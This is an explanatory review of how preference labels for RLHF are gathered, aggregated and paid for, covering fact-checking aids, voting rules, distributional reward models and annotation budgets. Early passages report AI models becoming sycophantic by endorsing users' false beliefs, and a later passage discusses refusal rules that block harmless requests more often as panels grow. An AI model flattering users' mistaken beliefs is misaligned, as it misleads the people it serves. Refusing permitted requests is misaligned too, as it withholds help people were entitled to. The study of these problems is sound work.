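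In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models four extra pieces of information: an answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely it matched the prompt. The models became better at separating preferred from rejected answers, with scores rising from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84 on a standard measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But none of the added information measures factual accuracy. A model that predicts annotators' choices better will also reproduce their mistakes better, so the higher scores are not evidence of more accurate answers.

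Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a false belief. They prove that a suitable penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible. They haven't tested the method in training. It also relies on detecting both the user's false belief and the model's agreement with it, which is hard when either is only implied.

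More direct evidence comes from giving annotators help with checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked annotators who could search the web to judge whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker, and compared all verdicts with labels from high-quality human annotators.

| Who checked the sentences | Accuracy |
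|---|---|
| One annotator, without AI help | 75.1% |
| Majority of annotators, without AI help | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with annotators replacing it on its 280 least confident verdicts | 89.3% |
| The same, with AI-selected evidence shown to annotators | 91.3% |

The combination worked because the AI was right only 60.5% of the time on those 280 sentences, compared with 71.3% for the annotators' majority. Showing annotators search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and didn't reduce it when the verdict was wrong. When annotators also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were even more accurate if the AI was right, but significantly less accurate than unassisted annotators if it was wrong.

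These benefits may not last. By a later round, when many annotators had gained experience, individual accuracy without AI help had risen to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made annotators less accurate. Jain and colleagues did not test extra time alone. Extra time probably helps most when annotators also have good sources.

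Critiques can direct annotators to a specific error, such as the claim about spacing the juice and the tablet. But like showing the AI's verdict, showing a persuasive critique can lead an annotator to abandon a correct judgement. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 study of CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for errors in other models' work. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

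Critiques may also miss errors. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing AI judges, annotators reviewed only the problems that those judges had flagged in records of AI agents' work. This saves much effort and shows how often the flags are right, but not how many errors the judges missed. Annotators could estimate that number by also checking a random sample of unflagged work.

The remaining option is to let the model or the annotator abstain. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. A model that is right with probability p then gains by answering only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). It should always guess if c is 0, but if c is 3 it should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Ordinary comparisons may teach the model to guess instead of abstaining if, as *The Polite Liar* claims, annotators penalise answers that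 admit uncertainty. But too high a penalty for wrong answers would make the model refuse questions it could have answered well, and the method works only where someone can establish which answers are wrong.

Annotators could also have a button for claims they can't verify. Jain and colleagues provided one, but they asked people to avoid it and counted its use as an error, so their study doesn't show whether it improves training data. In the grapefruit comparison, an annotator who didn't know whether spacing works could say so instead of choosing the answer that reads better. The developer would need to send the pair to someone who can check it, because discarding such pairs would remove the hardest factual claims from the reward.

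## Turning disagreement into a reward: whose answer counts

Annotators who read carefully, check the facts and give stable answers will still disagree on contested questions, but training needs one reward for each response. The right way to turn conflicting labels into that reward depends on why the developer asked people for them.

### What a label stands for

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that annotators can play. In the extension model, they apply the developer's own beliefs or preferences to cases the developer has no time to judge, so the developer may overrule any label that seems wrong. In the evidence model, a label is evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or about a community, such as whether its members find a joke offensive. In the authority model, a label counts because of who gave it. Annotators who represent the public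 act like a small legislature, and a developer who has agreed to this arrangement has a reason to follow their decision even while disagreeing.

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension and the 2022 work by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence. OpenAI's researchers answered annotators' questions about hard cases, tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time, and wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Bai and colleagues let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, did not select them for agreement, and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. But only one worker labeled each pair, so no comparison combined several people's judgments.

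Suppose 60 of 100 annotators call a reply unsafe and 40 call it safe, close to the split over the lynching tree conversation. That split means something different in each role.

| Role | Question that fits it | What the developer can conclude | Label for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Does this reply break company policy? | The policy is unclear, or many annotators misapplied it | The developer's own verdict, or the majority's as a guess at it |
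| Evidence about a fact | Given what you know, would this dose cause harm? | It probably would, if annotators' errors are independent | Usually "unsafe" |
| Evidence about a community | Do you find this reply unsafe? | About 60% of the community objects | 60% |
| Authority | Should the chatbot be able to say this? | The panel has voted against it | "Unsafe" under majority rule, though another rule may be fairer |

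For questions of fact, the number of annotators matters as well as the percentage who agree. Suppose each annotator is independently right 60% of the time, and the two possible answers seemed equally likely beforehand. A 60 to 40 split then makes the majority's answer over 3,000 times as likely as the other, while a three to two split, the same percentage, makes it only 1.5 times as likely. This calculation assumes that annotators err independently, so even the larger panel is weak evidence if the same confident sentence misled them all.

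Many preference labels combine several of these questions. Suppose annotators split 60 to 40 between the two drug answers. No single treatment of that split suits every question behind it. Whether the dose in answer B is right is a question of fact. Coyne would let the company decide whether the answer should be warm or formal, because it has a stake in how its product sounds. Reasonable people disagree about whether a chatbot should recommend a drug at all when the trials conflict, so Coyne allows extension or authority there but rules out evidence.

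Coyne proposes asking the questions separately, with annotators and a rule suited to each. Somebody must still decide how much weight to give a wrong dose relative to a good tone, and Coyne concedes that developers would have to choose what role annotators play in that decision too.

The scheme also requires developers to sort questions correctly. One of Coyne's own examples is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Coyne assigns this question to authority. A representative panel may have the standing to decide whether the chatbot discusses elections, but who won is a matter of fact that the panel's vote can't change.

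Some combinations of roles are contradictory. For example, a company that says its annotators speak for the public, but removes those who disagree with its staff, claims to give annotators authority while using them as an extension of its staff. Coyne warns that this can make the company seem less responsible for harmful outputs, even though it still makes the decisions.

### Rules for combining labels

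After choosing a role, the developer still needs a rule for combining the annotators' judgments. Suppose 100 annotators rate three condolence messages: a secular one, one that briefly mentions prayer, and one that is mostly a long prayer. Sixty annotators give the secular message 5, the brief mention 4 and the long prayer 1. The other 40 give the brief mention 5, the long prayer 4 and the secular message 1.

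| Rule | What the developer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Gives each pair the label that most annotators chose | Secular message first, because it beats each of the others 60 to 40 |
| Training on every label | Keeps all the individual choices | Brief mention first |
| Averaging | Takes the mean rating | Brief mention 4.4, secular 3.4, long prayer 2.2 |
| Dropping disputed items | Keeps only the pairs on which everyone agrees | Brief mention above long prayer, and no label for the secular message |
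| Protecting the worst-off group | Picks the message with the highest score from the group that likes it least | Brief mention, with a lowest group score of 4 |
| Personal reward models | Scores the messages separately for each user | Secular for 60 people, brief mention for 40 |

According to *Diverging Preferences*, developers of reward models usually take the majority vote. This suits extension, where a dissenting label is probably a mistake, but it gives a pair split 51 to 49 the same training label as a unanimous one. Averaging reflects how strongly people feel, but only within the limits of the scale, so an annotator who finds the long prayer tedious and one who finds it deeply offensive may both give it a 1.

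If the developer drops disputed pairs, the reward model will still score secular messages during training, using whatever it learned from other pairs. So the developer gives up control over the answer without making the reward neutral.

Group-aware objectives such as MaxMin-RLHF score a response by how well it serves the group that likes it least. Coyne describes a related method, by Ramesh and colleagues (2024), which gives priority to the groups whose preferences the model fits worst. These methods protect minorities from being outvoted, but the developer has to define the groups first, and a small group with unusual tastes can decide the outcome for everyone.

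Personal reward models avoid a compromise when only the user is affected, but they require many labels from each person. The typical PRISM participant had six conversations, which was too few. Personal models also can't settle the dispute over advice to physically discipline pets, because they would reward that advice for the people most likely to act on it.

A developer could instead train the model to reproduce the split, so that it gives the secular message 60% of the time. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model to match the spread of people's answers to opinion surveys. On new questions, its average distance from the human answers was 0.13, where 0 is a perfect match. The original model's average distance was 0.22 across the dataset. Models trained this way on quiz-show answers lost some of their ability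 to write creatively. Matching the split makes sense for simulating a survey, but a model has no reason to give a reply 40% of the time just because 40% of annotators consider it safe.

### Why training on every label resembles a Borda count

In the condolence example, training on every label puts the brief mention first, although 60% of annotators prefer the secular message to it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the Bradley-Terry formula, fitted to pooled choices, ranks responses by their Borda count. This is a voting rule named after the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. In this setting, a response's Borda count is the share of annotators who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses:

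- secular message: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.60
- brief mention: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.70
- long prayer: (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.20

If the secular message scores 0, the fitted rewards are about 0.31 for the brief mention and −1.24 for the long prayer. The formula predicts that 58% of annotators prefer the brief mention to the secular message, but only 40% do. Its score gaps have to add up, so it can't represent all three results: the secular message narrowly beats both the brief mention and the long prayer, while the brief mention beats the long prayer unanimously. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a free choice of score for each response. Real reward models only approximate these conditions.

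*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Borda count favours responses that are broadly acceptable over those that some people love and others hate. Critics say this rewards blandness. If the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before training, the result is the Copeland rule instead, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. The secular message wins both of its contests, so this routine step in preparing the data changes the winner even though nobody changes their vote.

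Either result is defensible. The secular message is a Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other option head to head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the fact that Borda can miss such a winner among its known failures. But the brief mention is everyone's first or second choice, while 40 people rank the secular message last.

The winner can also depend on which other responses the model happened to write, which is harder to defend. Without the long prayer, the secular message would beat the brief mention 60 to 40 under either rule. Adding the long prayer, which nobody ranks first, makes the brief mention win under a Borda count. If the model then writes four nearly identical versions of the brief mention, each version ties with its copies and its count falls to 0.58, so the secular message wins again with 0.60. Halpern and colleagues point out that language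 models readily produce such near-duplicates, so a reward may depend partly on how many times an answer was paraphrased.

A Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60 who like the secular message claimed to prefer the long prayer to the brief mention, the brief mention's count would fall to 0.40 and their favourite would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues raise this as a weakness of RLHF. Contractors who never learn what their labels changed have little reason to try it, but an organised group of users rating their own conversations might.

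*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues (2025) that RLHF does respect majorities if only one person labels each comparison. This is compatible with the Borda result, because the majority in each comparison is then that one person's choice, and the Borda count is the number of comparisons a response won.

If a reward model scores a response as a weighted sum of its features, standard training can lead it to rank one response above another that every annotator prefers. Ge and colleagues (2024) proved this, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). It can happen because training picks the weights that best fit all the comparisons together, and those weights can get a unanimous comparison wrong. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that makes fewer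 of these mistakes.

In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) designed training objectives that approximate other voting rules, including Copeland and Kemeny. Kemeny picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes. Nash learning from human feedback doesn't give each response a single score. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) links this method to the maximal lotteries rule, which picks a random mixture of responses that no other response would beat on average. For the condolence messages, this means always giving the secular one. An and colleagues cite Arrow's impossibility theorem to explain that different voting rules satisfy different sets of desirable conditions, so developers have to choose which conditions matter most.

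### What pooled comparisons hide

Pooled comparisons don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admission. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, US aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of usefulness from a paragraph about the grant and the other 20% gain 10 points. Including the paragraph raises average usefulness by 1.2 points. If the 20% gained only 2 points, including it would lower the average by 0.4. The vote is 80 to 20 against the paragraph in both cases, so no training method can recover the difference from the votes.

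The problem is smaller when personal differences have a similar spread for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a standard reward model in that case ranks responses by their average usefulness. They also warn against always giving extra weight to strong feelings, since following the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Pooled comparisons can't show whether anyone firmly disagrees. If 75% of labels favour drug answer A, everyone may lean slightly towards A, or a quarter of people may firmly reject it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous choices between two answers determine only the overall share, which is compatible with a wide range of explanations. The table shows three, all with the same Bradley-Terry gap of 1.10.

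| What produces the 75% | Two people disagree | The same person changes her answer | Would say "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A three times in four | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Three-quarters always pick A, and a quarter always pick B | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Half always pick A, and half have no preference and guess | 37.5% | 25% | 50% |

The best way to handle the labels differs in each case. If everyone leans towards A, the developer can treat the other labels as noise. If a quarter of people always pick B, training the model to give A gives them an answer they always reject. If half have no preference, either answer will do for them, and the 75% makes A look more contested than it is.

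Saravanan and colleagues show that two changes to data collection separate the cases. Asking the same people again measures persistent disagreement:

τ = 2 × (how often two people disagree − how often one person disagrees with herself)

For the three cases in the table, τ is 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Adding a "no preference" option measures how many annotators have no preference. Neither change is enough alone, because repeats can't show how many people are guessing, and a "no preference" option can't separate people who waver from people who are firmly split.

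The proof assumes that a person's first and second answers to a question are independent given her underlying view. But she may remember her first choice and repeat it, which would make disagreement look more persistent than it is. Persistent disagreement can also come from a repeated mistake, for instance if some annotators always skip the end of a response. The experiments used only simulated data, with 512 ordinary labels for each question, while real preference datasets often have one to five. Developers could more realistically estimate τ for a whole category, such as medical questions, than for a single pair.

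### Reward models that predict disagreement

A distributional reward model predicts the spread of judgements about a response as well as their average. *Diverging Preferences* trained one that gives each response a mean and a variance, so each score is a bell curve instead of a single number. To predict how annotators will label a pair, the model takes the difference between the two scores. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference.

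Suppose answer A has a mean of 1 and answer B a mean of 0. If both have a standard deviation of 0.2, the model predicts that 92% of annotators will slightly prefer A and almost nobody will prefer B. If both have a standard deviation of 1, it predicts that 36% will significantly prefer A, 28% will slightly prefer it, 22% will call it a tie and 14% will prefer B. These figures treat the two scores as independent, but in training the researchers accounted for similar answers receiving similar scores. Training adjusts the means and variances until the predictions match the annotators' labels, including ties and strengths of preference. The earlier version by Siththaranjan and colleagues used only which answer each annotator chose.

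The researchers then tested whether reward models could identify strongly disputed pairs, meaning those with significant preferences on both sides. The detection score is the probability that a model rates a random disputed pair as more disputed than a random undisputed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Reward model, tested on MultiPref | Accuracy in predicting choices | Detection of disputed pairs |
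|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 0.648 | 0.438 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance model | 0.533 | 0.549 |
| New mean-and-variance model | 0.664 | 0.615 |

Training a standard model on every label made it less confident on pairs where annotators agreed, but no better at finding the disputed ones. The new model detected disputes better and predicted choices just as well. On HelpSteer2, its detection score was 0.582, while a model that predicted how many annotators would give each rating from 1 to 5 scored 0.648, with slightly lower accuracy.

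The model still detects disputed pairs poorly. About 11% of MultiPref pairs are strongly disputed. If the model's dispute scores follow bell curves, a detection score of 0.615 means that flagging the 11% of pairs with the highest dispute scores would catch about a fifth of the disputed ones, and four flags in five would be false alarms. The model also learns from just one label per person on each pair, so its variance could reflect either firm disagreement between people or individuals who waver.

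Even an imperfect estimate of disagreement can be useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which half the comparisons asked which response was more helpful and half which was less harmful. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. A distributional model, which predicts a distribution of scores for each response, did worse when responses were ranked by their average scores, at 32.1%. Ranking them by the low end of each distribution reduced the rate to 13.4%. With this ranking, accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

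The researchers tested only the reward models and didn't use them to train a chatbot. Pessimistic scoring is also another aggregation rule, because it gives great weight to whoever likes a response least. That may be right for instructions on making a weapon, but it could remove anything distinctive from condolence messages.

### Does keeping disagreement make a model safer?

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, compared rules for aggregating ratings by training models on the results. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five responses on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender. An average of 3.1 people rated each response.

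Ali and colleagues report that men gave lower toxicity ratings than women (by 18%). Conservative participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberal participants (by about 27%), and Black participants gave higher ones than White participants (by 44%). These percentages are differences in odds, not in the ratings themselves. If half of women agreed that a response was toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that about 45% of men did.

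The researchers then used DPO to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on toxicity labels combined in five ways. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1.

| Labels used for training | Average fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | 0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | 0.158 |
| One person's rating | 0.146 |
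| Only items with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking the majority vote did. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by only 0.035. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement provides useful information about safety and that inclusive methods make models safer.

The results in the table show that majority vote wastes information when there are few annotators and many possible ratings, but not that a model has to learn from the disagreement itself. Averaging, like majority vote, removes disagreement by leaving one label per response, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. With about three annotators and five possible ratings, often no rating had a majority, and the researchers then chose one at random. This probably explains why majority vote did little better than using one person's rating.

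The amount of training data differed too. Keeping every rating gave about three times as many labels as majority vote, while requiring unanimity discarded most of the responses. The difference in data can't explain why averaging did well, but it probably contributed to the poor result for unanimity. Larger models, other subjects or bigger panels could change how the methods rank.

To measure the outcome, GPT-4o-mini applied a single standard of toxicity to every response, although the study began by showing that people's standards differ. A lower toxicity score therefore doesn't mean that the model serves more people's values. Two experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses.

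### When several answers are acceptable

Some disagreement comes from forcing people to choose between answers they would accept. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. An annotator may accept either date, but a rule that keeps only the most popular answer will reward just one.

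Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to prompts about religion, language, work and other local subjects. Three participants judged each of 107 prompts, marking each of three responses as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses had majority support. Chua and colleagues call the additional responses a hidden consensus because choosing a single winner would discard them.

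The 79% could result simply from people accepting most responses. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each person had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The figure therefore does not show that particular groups of answers reflect different cultural outlooks. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of that, though Chua and colleagues present only a few examples.

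The study also didn't train a reward model, and standard training doesn't keep only the response with the highest reward. Two responses with equal rewards keep the same relative probability they had before training. The danger is that a small difference in reward, perhaps from one participant's vote, can become a large difference in how often the model gives each response.

Its method of asking about each answer separately is still useful. When people must choose between 1957 and 1963, they seem to disagree about history, but separate judgements can show that they accept both dates. The developer can then reward an answer that explains what happened in each year, whereas a vote could only have picked one date.

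### The case for one enforced policy

A company can also decide the answer itself, write it into a policy and pay annotators to apply it. Coyne gives two reasons for this approach, called extension. The first is that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products speak, especially in matters of style. The second is that it should be clear who is responsible if a chatbot causes harm, and a company that defers to a panel can blame the panel.

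A policy also lets users learn what to expect, and it gives two people who ask the same dangerous question the same treatment. Personal reward models can't offer this consistency, and neither can a panel whose verdict depends on which five people happened to see the item. The user's own preference is also a poor reason to give a response that could hurt someone outside the conversation.

A single policy can follow a rule other than majority vote. *Diverging Preferences* mentions refusing whenever anyone thinks it would be unsafe to comply. This rule protects a minority that sees a danger others miss, but it gets stricter as annotators are added. If 5% of people would object to a harmless request, a panel of three will block it 14% of the time and a panel of 20 will block it 64% of the time. Requiring a set percentage of annotators to object would avoid this.

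The objection to an enforced policy is that a few employees decide contested questions for everyone who uses the product. Coyne sees this as a risk of elitism and paternalism, and favours binding public input on politically controversial matters. Developers can combine public input with a single policy through what they call collective constitutional AI, in which a representative group of people outside the company chooses the principles and a language model applies them. The group's members may still disagree about a principle, so they need a voting rule. But they can argue about it openly before training starts, instead of having the outcome depend on whichever formula turns their labels into a reward.

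## What annotation costs and how to spend a budget

Large panels, repeated questions and separate labels for accuracy and tone all help a developer interpret disagreement, but each takes more human time. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between them, and the choice depends on what one label costs.

### The price of one label

The basic price of a label is the hourly rate multiplied by the time the judgement takes. The Fortune article *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Mercor, which hires professionals to train AI models, advertises an average of $86 an hour. At that rate, if a careful comparison takes five minutes, each label costs about $7.20. Having three annotators label each of 100,000 pairs would take 25,000 hours and cost about $2.15 million.

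That covers only the labelling itself. Some labels turn out to be unusable, somebody has to check a sample of the rest, and annotators need training. The cost of one usable label is then

c = (w · m / 60) · (1 + v) / (1 − d) + T / n

Here w is the hourly rate, m the minutes per label, v the share of labels that a second person checks, d the share discarded, T the total cost of training and n the number of usable labels. Suppose the developer discards 10% of labels, pays a reviewer the same rate to spend five minutes checking every tenth label, and gives 200 annotators four hours of paid training each. Each usable label then costs $8.99 and the project costs $2.70 million, about a quarter more than the simple estimate. Mercor's fee would be extra, because the $86 is what its contractors earn.

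Both the hourly rate and the time per annotation vary widely. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project that simulated human feedback, paid crowd workers 25 cents a pair, assuming each pair would take about a minute and workers should earn $15 an hour. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a commercial job board, listed a median advertised rate of $50 an hour on December 5, 2026, based on 3,262 rates from 49 platforms. At the top of the range, recruiters offered attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

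| Pay and time per label | Cost of one label | 100,000 pairs, three labels each |
|---|---|---|
| $15 an hour, one minute (*AlpacaFarm*) | $0.25 | $75,000 |
| $15 an hour, five minutes | $1.25 | $375,000 |
| $50 an hour, five minutes (median on AITraining.jobs) | $4.17 | $1.25 million |
| $86 an hour, five minutes (Mercor's average) | $7.17 | $2.15 million |
| $400 an hour, five minutes (attorneys, PYMNTS) | $33.33 | $10 million |

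Five minutes may be far too short for a medical answer. An annotator who looks up every claim could easily need 20 minutes, which costs $29 a label at $86 an hour. By contrast, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of open reward models, reports that fewer than 20 trained annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents a pair. If the five-minute pairs cost 70 cents, the rate was $8.40 an hour. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, so the annotation probably cost less than $85,000 in total.

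### From quick comparisons to written criteria

The crowd workers in *AlpacaFarm* only had to pick the better of two answers. Much of the expensive work now is writing down what a good answer would contain. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese-language feature, explains the shift. Models improved quickly at software, where rewards are verifiable, but no comparable test existed for a financial analysis or advertising copy. AI companies therefore set out to create one, and have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write detailed criteria for good work.

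At Mercor, contractors use detailed rubrics to grade a model's attempts at small professional tasks, such as writing a financial memo or a legal brief. Angelo found postings that ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. The company said it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, four-fifths of them in the United States. In January 2026 it claimed to pay them about $2 million a day. By August the figure had passed $4 million a day for 30,000 contractors, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Star. Spread evenly, that is about $930 a week for each contractor, or about 11 hours of work at $86 an hour. This fits Angelo's account that some people work ten hours a week and others 40 or more.

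Criteria cost more than comparisons, but a developer can reuse them. Suppose a finance expert on $150 an hour takes three hours to write a question, an ideal answer and a list of criteria. The same $450 would pay for about 63 comparisons at $7.17 each, and each comparison covers only one pair of answers. The list can grade every answer the model gives to that question, but it also gives one person's opinion much more influence. If someone writing criteria for condolence messages thinks they should never mention God, and nobody reviews the list, that view affects the reward thousands of times instead of once.

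Some data work is still low-paid. The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a median wage of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds of respondents also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. Someone who works 29 paid hours at the median wage and waits eight unpaid hours earns $435 for 37 hours, or less than $12 an hour.

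### How working conditions affect the labels

More than half of the surveyed workers who had an estimated time for each task said it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics as a problem. These are workers' own assessments, collected by organisations that campaign on their behalf, and nobody compared the labels with better ones. Still, these conditions could plausibly make labels less accurate. A tighter time limit, for example, would probably make annotators even more likely to skip the ends of answers.

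Projects can also end without warning. The Chinese feature follows a writer (pseudonym Katya) who lost her content-marketing work to AI and joined a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote example questions, ideal answers and criteria. Each task took several hours. Nobody told her which company the data was for or how it would be used. The project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. Her next offer came early one Sunday evening, and the introductory meeting was 45 minutes after she signed. She was afraid of losing that job too, so she worked until she had to sleep. She rated chatbot conversations, partly on whether the chatbot's tone was suitable. Many of the conversations were apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English.

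Each part of this story could lower label quality. A worker who doesn't know the purpose of a task has to guess at anything the instructions leave out, and one who labels late into the night will make more mistakes. When a team dissolves after a few days, its shared understanding of the criteria is lost. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes similar insecurity even among specialists earning $150 an hour or more.

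The work also has attractions. According to Angelo, Mercor's jobs are fully remote with no set hours, and the union's report acknowledges that data workers value flexible and accessible work. Katya enjoyed her first project and thought it paid well.

Companies have a reason to press for speed and monitor closely, because they can't see how much care went into a label. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats this as moral hazard, since the annotator has to make the effort and the company can't observe the quality directly. Suppose a company pays $7.17 for each label however long it takes. An annotator who skims for one minute instead of reading for five saves four minutes, worth $5.73 at a rate of $7.17 per five minutes. If the company checks a tenth of all labels, and a check exposes half of the skimmed ones, the skimmer loses only 36 cents per label on average when the company refuses to pay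 for exposed labels. To make careful reading worthwhile, the penalty for each exposed label would have to exceed $115, the pay for 16 labels.

Losing all future work is a penalty of that size. This penalty suits tasks with a right answer, such as checking a dose. On a contested question, a reviewer can only compare the label with another opinion, so a harsh penalty would teach honest annotators to guess what the reviewer thinks.

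### More items or more annotators

A budget of 300,000 labels can cover 300,000 pairs once, 100,000 pairs three times or 3,000 pairs a hundred times. Adding annotators per pair makes each pair's average label more reliable, as the Spearman-Brown formula describes, but the budget covers fewer pairs.

The best split depends on whether the same people label everything. Suppose a developer wants to estimate a chatbot's average safety score from N conversations, and the same K annotators rate all of them. The variance of the estimate is

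V(items) / N + V(annotators) / K + V(residual) / (N · K)

The middle term comes from annotators' habits, such as being strict. Adding conversations doesn't reduce it, because a strict annotator is strict about the new ones too. If each conversation gets new annotators, their habits average out over all N · K ratings. The table gives the typical error with a budget of 1,000 ratings and variances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

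| Annotators per conversation | Conversations | Error, same annotators throughout | Error, new annotators each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 40 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

The best number of ratings per conversation is one if the annotators are new each time, but about 25 if the same annotators work throughout. A developer who ignores annotators' habits will therefore hire too few people.

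Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, looked for the same effect in real ratings, including those of the 350 DICES conversations. They simulated two chatbots, one with the human annotators' labels and the other with the same labels after 30% were changed at random. A good test should conclude that the first chatbot matches people better. The researchers looked for the smallest number of ratings that would show this at the usual level of significance, and for the split between conversations and annotators that showed it most clearly.

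On two measures that compare the whole spread of labels, 40 annotators per conversation worked best when the simulation drew annotators separately for each conversation, which hides their habits. The best number rose to 100 when the simulation kept the same annotators throughout. Both measures needed 1,000 ratings. For accuracy, which compares only the most common label, 40 was best either way, but the test needed 5,000 ratings.

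The figure of 100 ratings per conversation is approximate, because it was the largest number the researchers tried and the next one down was 80. It also means a budget of 1,000 ratings covers only ten conversations. Ten were enough in the simulation because the second chatbot's faults were spread at random over every conversation. A real chatbot may handle most subjects well and fail only when users mention self-harm, and a test with ten conversations could easily miss that.

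The result also depends on the data. In a set of social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20, one annotator per comment was best for accuracy. But when the simulation kept each batch's annotators together, the test needed 2,500 ratings instead of 500.

The evidence so far concerns evaluation, and the evidence for training is less direct. One label per pair can be enough for a reward model, and extra pairs show it more kinds of answers, which favours buying more pairs over more labels per pair. But too much label noise can cause over-optimisation, in which answers get worse while the reward model's scores keep rising. When *AlpacaFarm* reversed labels at random, 25% was the lowest rate it tested that caused this, and 17.5% did not. If each annotator is wrong a quarter of the time, the majority of three is wrong 15.6% of the time, so three labels per pair would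 bring the noise below both figures. However, the experiment varied only the noise, so it didn't test whether three labels per pair are better than three times as many pairs.

The calculation also assumes that the minority is wrong, which may not be true on a contested question. A developer who needs to know which pairs are contested could split the same 300,000 labels, with annotators judging 250,000 pairs once and another 5,000 pairs ten times each. The larger set would train the reward model on many kinds of answers, and the smaller one would show where people disagree.

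### Human labels against cheaper AI labels

A developer can also save money by having AI models do some of the labelling. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) spent equal amounts on human and AI preference data and compared the models trained on each. They estimated that a human preference costs $1.30, based on an earlier project in which crowd workers tried to provoke harmful answers. For the synthetic data, one model wrote conversations with two possible answers and another judged the answers. This cost about 1 cent a pair for helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries. Nearly all of the money went on judging ($1,053 of the $1,068 for the helpfulness data) because the judge compared each pair 32 times.

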